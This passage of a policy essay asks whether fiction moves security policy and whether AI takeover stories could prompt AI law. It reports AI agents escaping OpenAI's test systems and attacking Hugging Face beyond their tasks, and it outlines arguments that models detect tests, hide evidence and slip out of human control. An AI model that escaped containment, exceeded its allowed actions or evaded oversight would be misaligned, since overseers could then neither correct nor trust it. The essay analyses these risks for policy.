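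Green and Brock checked whether people who already feared psychiatric patients simply found the story more gripping. They asked 50 students for their opinions weeks before the students read it, and those opinions did not predict absorption. In another experiment, with 258 participants and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs then matched the story less closely. The effects were not always large. When 274 people read the story about the mall, the gap in opinions about psychiatric patients was only about three points.

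*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, combined 77 experimental comparisons from 2009 onwards, with 24,380 participants, on films, television series and radio dramas. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved their attitudes towards the story's position by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This put the average audience member closer to the story's position than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Behaviour moved by 0.21 standard deviations.

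Three further results from the review bear on security policy.

- The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.
- Only four studies measured whether people gave an issue a higher priority. The average effect was 0.16, with a range of uncertainty from −0.13 to 0.46.
- In the 14 comparisons between a story and a plain message with the same content, the story had no statistically clear advantage.

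The most serious gap in the research is that hardly anyone has measured whether stories change which dangers people treat as most urgent. Films and novels supposedly had this effect on Reagan and Clinton, who already believed that an attack on the United States would be bad. The result for plain messages suggests that a good briefing might persuade a president as well as a thriller does, if he paid it the same attention. A thriller's advantage may be that he is more willing to spend two hours on it.

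### Fiction and beliefs about world politics

In *Synthetic experiences*, Daniel and Musgrave (2017) applied the research on absorption to foreign policy. They argued that years of fiction can make people pay more or less attention to an issue, change their views on which strategies work, and reinforce mistaken beliefs. They illustrated this with Clancy's fiction but did not run an experiment. In the 2019 symposium on their article, they said they chose presidents and national security because sceptical scholars would least expect fiction to matter there.

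Valerie Hudson, in her reply in Sabaratnam and colleagues, argued that a story can help persuade other officials only if they know it too. She noted that the Pentagon had to arrange a special showing of *The Battle of Algiers* in 2003 because so few officers had seen it. Her point applies well to members of Congress who cite a novel in a debate, but less well to a president, who can make everyone listen. According to Kaplan's book, nobody else in the room had seen *WarGames*, but Vessey still looked for an answer to Reagan's question.

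The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether fiction influences opinion on banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. In Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe a survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Some people read questions about "killer robots" and others read questions about autonomous weapons.

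Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about the films, but this held only for the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter did not control how much science fiction people had seen, so the fans may already have differed from other people. The effect of the order of questions is better evidence, but it concerns a small group. In an earlier test, Carpenter had found that the label did not increase opposition, though it did seem to affect press coverage. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

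In Kearns and Young's experiment on *24*, by contrast, a clip of successful torture made students more supportive of torture. The two experiments tested different things, since hearing a phrase associated with films is a much weaker experience than watching a scene. Together they suggest that a vivid scene can have some immediate effect, while a passing reference has little.

People may also choose stories they already agree with. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, asked participants for their attitude to refugees and then let them choose texts about migration, written as either stories or plain explanations. In the first experiment, with 548 people, the preference for texts that matched the reader's attitude was stronger for stories, but a second experiment did not replicate this. If the first result is right, it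 counts against some theorists' expectation that entertainment reaches people who would avoid an argument they disagree with, and it supports David Sylvan's suspicion that officials read Clancy because they already agreed with him.

### Why officials may react differently

The best evidence that officials respond differently comes from a study of messages about childcare. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, compared three groups that read the same messages. One message told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other argued for the same policies without characters or a plot. The analysis covered 1,747 members of the public, 297 state legislators and 500 people recruited through a website that pays them to take part in studies.

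Members of the public who had opposed the policies supported them more after the story than after the plain message. Legislators who read the story, however, were less willing to promote the policies. This effect came mostly from Republicans who had opposed them from the start. Legislators also mentally argued with the story more than with the plain message (3.45 versus 2.93 on a seven-point scale). Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) first reported the legislators' reaction in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*.

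The study's results also only partly fit the theory of absorption. The website's volunteers found the story more absorbing than the plain message, as Green and Brock would predict. The larger and more representative public sample found it slightly less absorbing, yet it still persuaded opponents. Much of the earlier research used students or online volunteers, so its results may not apply even to ordinary voters.

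A security film might meet less resistance from officials than the story about Alisha and Jason did. Childcare was a partisan issue in most states, and legislators have reason to resist a story when they recognize an opponent's argument in it. In 1983, few people had partisan views about modems. A president watching a film at Camp David also isn't being lobbied, or doesn't feel that he is.

Expertise could make officials more or less receptive to a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, suggest that readers become critical when a story contradicts their own experience. A general who knows how missile launches work may dismiss a film over an error that no other viewer would notice. But Ware's advice kept *WarGames* accurate enough for the Pentagon to confirm it. Officials also act for reasons that experiments on belief cannot measure. Haldane thought the spy stories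 were ridiculous but responded to the public's anxiety.

Experiments estimate a story's average effect on hundreds of people, but most of the cases depend on its effect on one or two. A story with an average effect of 0.1 could have no effect on almost everyone and a large effect on a president.

### Scoring the cases

The table compares nine cases already discussed with two films that had little or no effect on policy. "Partly" means the evidence is mixed or that the condition held for only part of the policy.

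| Story and policy | Decision-maker met it | Insiders confirmed danger | Ready policy | Remedy within power | Real event | Opposition weak or late | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Queux's spy stories: Secret Service Bureau, 1909 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Trigger |
| *WarGames*: computer directive, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trigger |
| *The Day After*: softer line on Moscow, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Reinforcement |
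| *The Cobra Event*: medical stockpile, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trigger |
| Dark Winter: smallpox vaccine, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small trigger |
| Science fiction writers' papers: missile defence, 1983 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Little or none |
| *Red Storm Rising*: anti-satellite missile, 1986–88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | None on policy |
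| *24*: harsh interrogation, 2002 | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reinforcement at most |
| *Dead Reckoning*: order on AI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little or none |
| *Dr. Strangelove*: control of nuclear weapons, 1964 | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | None traced |
| *Contagion*: pandemic supplies, 2011–19 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | None traced |

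*Dr. Strangelove* is a comedy in which an American general launches a nuclear attack without the president's permission. When the film came out, some commanders already had the authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. Yet a former deputy secretary of defense denied that anyone else could authorise their use, and Common Dreams recounts that an expert at the Institute for Strategic Studies called the film's events "impossible on a dozen counts". A remedy was available, since President Kennedy had ordered electronic locks in 1962 for nuclear weapons in Europe, but the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, disliked them.

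*Contagion* had expert support and no organised opponents, but weak opposition does little to change policy if nobody is pushing for the change. The 2009 influenza pandemic was a real event similar to the film's scenario, but it was milder than people had feared. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, political leaders had dealt with the threat of new diseases "intermittently at best" since the 1990s, and even the SARS outbreak of 2003 held their attention only for a while.

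None of the four stories that probably triggered a policy clearly failed a condition, while four of the other seven did. This is roughly what we would expect if the conditions mattered. The remaining three stories, which did not clearly fail any condition but were not probable triggers, are more informative.

### Cases that break the pattern

*Dead Reckoning* is the strongest counterexample to these conditions. It meets five of them fully and the sixth in part, but it had almost no influence because Biden's staff were already writing the order. A ready policy and a real event both make it easier for a government to act, but they also make it more likely to act without the story. The officials who wrote the interrogation policy likewise had reason enough in the attacks of 11 September, without *24*. The conditions may therefore be better at predicting whether a policy will pass than whether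 a story will influence it.

A further condition could be that the ready policy had stalled. Ware's warning and the War Office's proposals had both been stalled for years, whereas nothing was holding up the order on AI. This condition is sensible and fits Kingdon's theory, but it was added to explain a case that did not fit, and with enough such additions a theory can explain any set of cases.

The Strategic Defense Initiative breaks the pattern in another way, because Reagan announced it without a ready policy, workable technology or a recent attack. A New America article quotes a White House technical adviser who called the proposal "a challenge to the scientific community to go invent something". The article's claim that Reagan consulted few or none of his own experts is too strong, given the Joint Chiefs' advice, but he did surprise most of the government, which left opponents no time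 to organise. A determined president can evidently do without most of the conditions. However, the case is weak evidence about the effect of stories, because the novelists' papers probably did not influence him.

The second condition, confirmation by insiders, helps a story move policy whether or not the story is accurate. In 1909 a trusted insider confirmed a spy network that was mostly imaginary, and in 1964 experts denied a danger that was real. The confirmation is also not always independent, since Ware and some of Clinton's experts had advised the storytellers too. Kirby's theory would predict this overlap, because the scientists who advise on a film are often the people officials consult.

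### Too few cases

Eleven cases are too few to establish six conditions. Even if each condition is treated as either met or not met, there are 64 possible combinations, and the eleven cases cover only a handful. The table also does not show whether insiders' confirmation matters more than a real event, because the two usually occur together.

The conditions inferred from the cases may also be shared only by coincidence. Suppose someone checks the four triggers for 20 independent features, each of which appears in half of all stories and has no influence on policy. The chance that all four share a given feature is 1 in 16 (0.5⁴), so the chance that they share at least one of the 20 is about 72 percent (1 − (15/16)²⁰). The conditions taken from Kingdon are less vulnerable to this problem because he did not develop his theory from these cases.

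The cases are also a poor sample. They are famous, nearly all are American, and four of the eleven concern Reagan, a former actor who watched films most weekends. Many of the scores are debatable, and whoever assigns them already knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to call a draft "ready" if the policy later passed.

A fairer test would begin with films chosen without regard to their effect on policy, such as the security films on the Reagan Library's list. One group of historians could judge which conditions each film met, using only papers written before its screening, while another group looked for effects on policy. If the films that met all six conditions had no more effect than those that met two or three, the conditions would be wrong, or at least useless for prediction.

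## Whether AI takeover stories share these features

The 1984 directive dealt with only one of the two threats in *WarGames*. Reagan's officials wrote rules about intruders and eavesdroppers, but none about the film's other threat, a computer that tries to start a nuclear war without orders. The plot therefore included an AI takeover, meaning an outcome in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes.

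### The machine in *WarGames*

The film opens with a surprise drill in which 22 percent of missile crews fail to launch. Officials replace the crews in the silos with a computer that has spent years simulating nuclear wars. When Lightman starts a game with it, the computer treats the game as real and carries on after he hangs up. It locks the officers out and begins working out the launch codes. The officers are afraid to unplug it because the silos' own computers would interpret the shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch. It gives up only after Lightman makes it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. The computer is pursuing the goal its designer gave it, without hostility to anyone, which is close to what many AI safety researchers now fear.

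Reagan's question to Vessey could have been about intruders or about machines with launch authority, and the six conditions help to explain why he got an answer only about intruders. Latham and the NSA already had firm views on intruders, and real ones turned up that summer. Nobody had a comparable proposal about machines with launch authority. That danger was also easy to deny in 1983, because missile crews still had to turn their keys. The film implies that people should keep the launch decision for themselves, and they already did. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, publicly affirmed that principle in November 2024.

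An earlier film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), focused more closely on a machine takeover. Joseph Sargent directed it from a novel by D. F. Jones. In the film, the American government seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it sole control of the nuclear arsenal. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two machines demand a link. When the governments cut it, the machines launch missiles until they get it back. By the end, Colossus has announced that it will run the world for humanity's own good, and its designer is its prisoner. No one seems to have credited the film with prompting a policy. In 1970 no insider was warning of a machine takeover, and no incident resembled one.

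### Readers and witnesses

Takeover stories now meet the first condition, that a decision-maker sees or reads the story. The most discussed is *AI 2027*, a written scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It follows a fictional company that uses AI to automate its own research. In one ending the resulting AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could slow AI down if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not stop. Two years earlier, Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and once made forecasts for OpenAI, presented much of the scenario's case in person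 to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026).

Nearly everyone knows the AI takeover plot from films. *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026) notes the long history of killer AI on screen. This familiarity may make such stories less likely to change policy. Reagan apparently learned something new about his government's computers from *WarGames*, whereas a president today has heard all his life that machines might take over.

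The second condition, confirmation by trusted insiders, depends on whom the decision-maker trusts. The people who build AI have been blunt about its dangers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that his former colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees backed him up. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Axios, 2026) quotes his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

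Senators could also hear from outside scientists at a closed session on 16 September, where the listed speakers included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

The president and his circle disagree. On 14 September President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax in a series of social media posts. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage that day, and the two agreed that the alarm was excessive, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). So the condition holds for Bernie Sanders and, by Solender's account, for dozens of other members of Congress, but not for the president.

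Outsiders also cannot check what the insiders are vouching for. The Pentagon could find out whether Willis Ware was right about open telephone lines, but there is no scientific way to determine the odds of an AI catastrophe, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Hubinger's 10 percent is the sincere opinion of someone close to the work, but a senator cannot tell whether it is more accurate than 1 percent or 50 percent.

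### Too many remedies

The third condition, a ready policy, is arguably met now that there are many bills. Ohio representative Greg Landsman told Solender that regulating AI is "so straightforward" compared with cutting the deficit. A year ago, the usual complaint was that nobody had a remedy. After a hearing in December 2025, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) described members of Congress who knew that AI would make cyberattacks much worse but had no idea what to do about it.

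The fourth condition is harder for AI takeover stories to meet. In 2001, people agreed on what a dose of smallpox vaccine did, and one department could buy the vaccine. Current AI proposals differ in what they would require, and their backers disagree about what the problem is.

| Proposal | Backers | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing before release | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | An act of Congress | Models may behave well because they recognise a test |
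| A human-operated "kill switch" | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | An act of Congress | Nobody can switch off copies that people have already downloaded |
| More openness, and less computing power for AI research | Kokotajlo | Government intervention | Companies would have to cut their main route to better models |
| A pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | An act of Congress and a new department | Developers abroad could continue |
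| A coordinated slowdown | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others | Agreement between governments | China has to consent |

The Sanders bill, which goes furthest, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, roughly AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. By November, *Reason* magazine reported, Casar was calling a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only AI that builds better AI, which is closer to the single fix of the older cases. But someone would have to decide what counts, and Kokotajlo told the senators that AIs already write almost all the code at the leading companies.

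His second proposal is at least measurable. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10 percent. The rest could go to customers and safety research. If the companies were really slowing down, he said, their progress towards automating research would slow visibly.

The kill switch has the broadest support, from members of both parties and part of the industry, but it fails in both films. Unplugging the computer in *WarGames* would launch the missiles, and Colossus has no switch because its designers thought one would make it vulnerable. These plot devices prove nothing, but Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that experts also doubt whether anyone could turn off every AI system, and many models are free to download.

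International agreement fails the fourth condition outright because another government must consent. Altman has said the companies need Washington's help most in this area. Trump argued in September that any slowdown would please only China. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, he said in November that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what they were.

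### Has there been an anthrax letter?

In July 2026, experimental models broke out of OpenAI's enclosed test systems, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Kokotajlo put the number of AI agents at about a thousand. He told the Senate that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks but went ahead, and that they had earlier scored reasonably well on alignment tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites reports that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, and that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI.

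The attack combines the two halves of *WarGames*. Software broke into somebody else's computers, as Lightman did, and no person had told it to. An ordinary newspaper reader would recognise this as the danger in the stories, or at least an early version of it, so the fifth condition seems to be met.

The July attack has not yet had the effect that the anthrax letters did, though. Spending on bioterrorism rose about tenfold after the letters, whereas the July attack killed nobody and led to no federal law. Nor did it cause the panic by itself. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the panic began in the second week of September, six weeks after the attack made the news, when millions of people read Coxon's resignation post and learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. People were reacting at least as much to the researchers'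 beliefs as to the attack. The AI industry does not see the July attack as its equivalent of the anthrax letters either. Curi found executives planning for a future "first example of significant real-world harm", which many insiders expected within six to twelve months of October 2026.

Other reports describe a different danger, which is people misusing AI. Curi describes a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covered a letter in which more than 100 companies said that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The obvious response to this danger is better cyber defence.

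That could still help a bill on AI takeover, just as letters containing anthrax once helped win support for buying smallpox vaccine. But the vaccine was ready to order. Here the specific, affordable purchase is security software, and Congress could easily buy that and consider the matter closed. As in 1984, Washington would then have made rules against intrusion but none about the machine itself.

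### A rich industry and a hostile president

Opposition to AI rules is strong and started early. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Landsman's claim that everyone, "including the industry", wants rules is therefore half true at best. OpenAI itself has taken both sides. Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, but in late July he had gone to Washington to push for the quick release of the model that had just attacked Hugging Face.

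Much of the economy now depends on building data centres, so the industry has allies it does not have to pay. ABC News reports that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay at the prospect of a slowdown.

Trump is the larger obstacle because he can veto a bill. He revoked Biden's order on AI when he returned to office and issued a fuller one of his own only in June 2026. In September, Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign of treating the warnings as urgent. The Democrats won both houses in November, and the newsletter *Transformer* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reported that Trump praised the "riches" AI would bring two days after the results.

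Only three of the older stories, *The Day After*, *Red Storm Rising* and *Dr. Strangelove*, faced organised opposition, and none of them triggered a policy. That is a small sample, but today's AI takeover stories resemble these three more than the other cases.

### Two readings of the evidence

There is a good case that these stories are about to change policy. *WarGames* needed one adviser at RAND to vouch for it, and here hundreds of people who build the systems say they are afraid of them. Some have lost something by saying so, including Coxon, who gave up his shares. The July attack was real. The bills exist but have stalled in Congress, so a story could contribute more now than *Dead Reckoning* could in 2023. Nobody in the White House is writing a superintelligence ban, so whatever gets one moving could fairly be called the trigger. The sixth condition could also change quickly. One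 Democratic aide reminded Curi that Washington put its differences aside during the 2008 financial crisis and again during COVID.

The sceptics' best point is that the takeover argument has more steps than Dark Winter's, and experts dispute most of them. Any doctor could follow Dark Winter's reasoning, and critics could argue about a single number, the ten infections per patient. Kokotajlo's version of the takeover argument is roughly that companies automate their research, so AIs design the next AIs, and some of these have goals that nobody intended. People fail to notice because the models recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are skilled enough at hacking to hide the evidence. Each generation then builds the next, until humans depend on AIs for every fact, as a board of directors might depend on its staff.

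July's events give the middle of this argument some support. The last step, from AIs that nobody understands to AIs that defeat everybody, is weaker. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that one AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with such medicine would have far better protection against an engineered plague. He concedes that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timetable, but so does the attack. I find his argument persuasive against the plague ending but much less so against takeover in general, since an AI that people already rely on might not need a plague.

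AI takeover stories also attract ridicule. Amodei had written that a swarm of AI agents might seize control of the internet within a year. In posts reproduced in RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026), Trump instead answered a claim that robots "will be marching into our Cities", which sounds like a film scene and is easier to laugh at than a forecast about software. Scholars ridicule such predictions too. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, compares talk of all-powerful AI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who approach the member with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the phrase "killer robots" made no significant difference in Young and Carpenter's survey, so the association with science fiction may do less harm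 among voters than among legislators.

The last objection is that AI companies warn about their products out of self-interest. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both issuing such warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may want to own a technology said to be powerful enough to end the world. Coxon denied this motive in advance, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026). He added that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Trump thought it suspicious that the companies wanted regulation, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Such a call is better evidence of sincerity, though a cynic could answer that large companies can afford rules that would bankrupt a smaller rival. Thomas Monath also stood to profit from the vaccine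 stockpile he recommended to Clinton, but that did not make him wrong about the shortage.

On balance, AI takeover stories reach decision-makers, and there are policies ready to adopt in response. The stories also have partial confirmation, a real event that frightened people without hurting anyone, and several remedies, though none is as simple as buying vaccine. They clearly fail on opposition, because the proposed policies face too much of it. As of early December 2026, a law against AI takeover looked unlikely before a serious accident, and if a law followed an accident, the accident would be the main reason it passed.

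### The companies rehearse the day after

The AI companies appear to have reached the same conclusion. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with agents escaping from a company's internal tests or with a criminal using a model in a way nobody foresaw. The executives expect the public to turn against the industry, the Democrats to move fast to shut AI down, and Congress not to know how to respond. They also expect the economy to suffer if construction slows.

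OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not treat any as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. RAND has also applied its "Day After" method to AI scenarios. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on exercises about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), including one called "Robot Insurgency".

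The companies' exercises have a different purpose. According to Curi, executives know that no regulation can pass now, and they are hurrying to educate members of Congress to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after the first disaster. This puts Kingdon's theory into practice by having a proposal ready before the policy window opens. Donald Latham's 1984 directive favoured his old agency, and a law that AI companies had prepared in advance would probably favour those companies.

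Sean Lawson, who has long studied the rhetoric of cybersecurity, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that the exercise repeats a script American cyber policy has followed since the 1990s. Somebody describes a catastrophe as inevitable, assumes that the public will panic, and predicts that Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence. Lawson calls such exercises a kind of fiction and says they can work like content marketing aimed at members of Congress. One of his examples is a 1996 RAND study in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the real war with Iran this year, he writes, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

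On this view, such stories do harm by leading policymakers to prepare for the wrong threat. In a 2019 article, Lawson and Michael Middleton traced 25 years of warnings about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", nearly all of them about physical destruction. But when Russia attacked in 2016, it stole emails and spread propaganda during an election.

Although Lawson criticizes official fiction, he carelessly repeats an inflated account of its most famous success. He writes that Reagan claimed in his diary that *The Day After* had helped to change his views on nuclear war, but the diary contains no such claim.

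His objection is still strong. The best reply is that officials in the 1990s had to imagine an ability that nobody had demonstrated, whereas AI agents have now carried out an attack on their own. Serious cyberattacks also eventually happened. The NotPetya malware cost companies around the world billions of dollars in 2017, and in 2021 criminals stopped the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast for several days. Lawson doesn't object to planning itself, and agrees with Eisenhower that it is indispensable even when the plans are useless.

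This reply answers the charge that the danger is invented, but not the charge that the exercises rehearse the wrong version of it. Everyone would notice a blackout, whereas Kokotajlo fears that nobody will notice anything wrong until it is too late. Legislators who have spent a year hearing about blackouts might be well prepared for one but no better prepared for a danger that goes unnoticed.

### What harm would look like

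The British agency founded after the spy stories of 1909 began by hunting a mostly imaginary enemy. An AI law would be harmful in a similar way if Congress passed it within weeks of an attack and gave officials broad powers, which they then used mainly on people and programs that had nothing to do with takeover. Restrictions on free, downloadable models could plausibly fit this description. They might be justified, but they would also benefit the largest companies, and a frightened legislature would struggle to distinguish restrictions that were needed from ones that mainly served those companies.

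Takeover stories could also speed up what they warn against. If superintelligence is as powerful as *AI 2027* depicts, a government might decide that it must build it before its rival does, and Vance's answer about China shows how easily a government could reach that conclusion. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent, all-powerful AI have backfired, and he quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says nearly all of them have been wrong. Mock's verdict looks too harsh after July 2026, but the forecasters could be right about the technology and still have made the race worse.

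A few people may act on the stories themselves. In the spring of 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, but it got no further than the gate. According to *On AI Doom*, he was carrying papers that set out his belief that AI companies were driving humanity to near-certain extinction. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) records that within hours Altman publicly acknowledged that anxiety about AI was justified. Those who issue warnings need not stop because of one attacker, but they have reason to be careful about how certain they sound.

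Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines that deceive and overthrow their makers. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that models might learn from such writing that this is how an AI behaves. If Turner is right, warnings about AI are reaching the systems they warn about, much as American warnings about germ weapons reached al-Qaeda.
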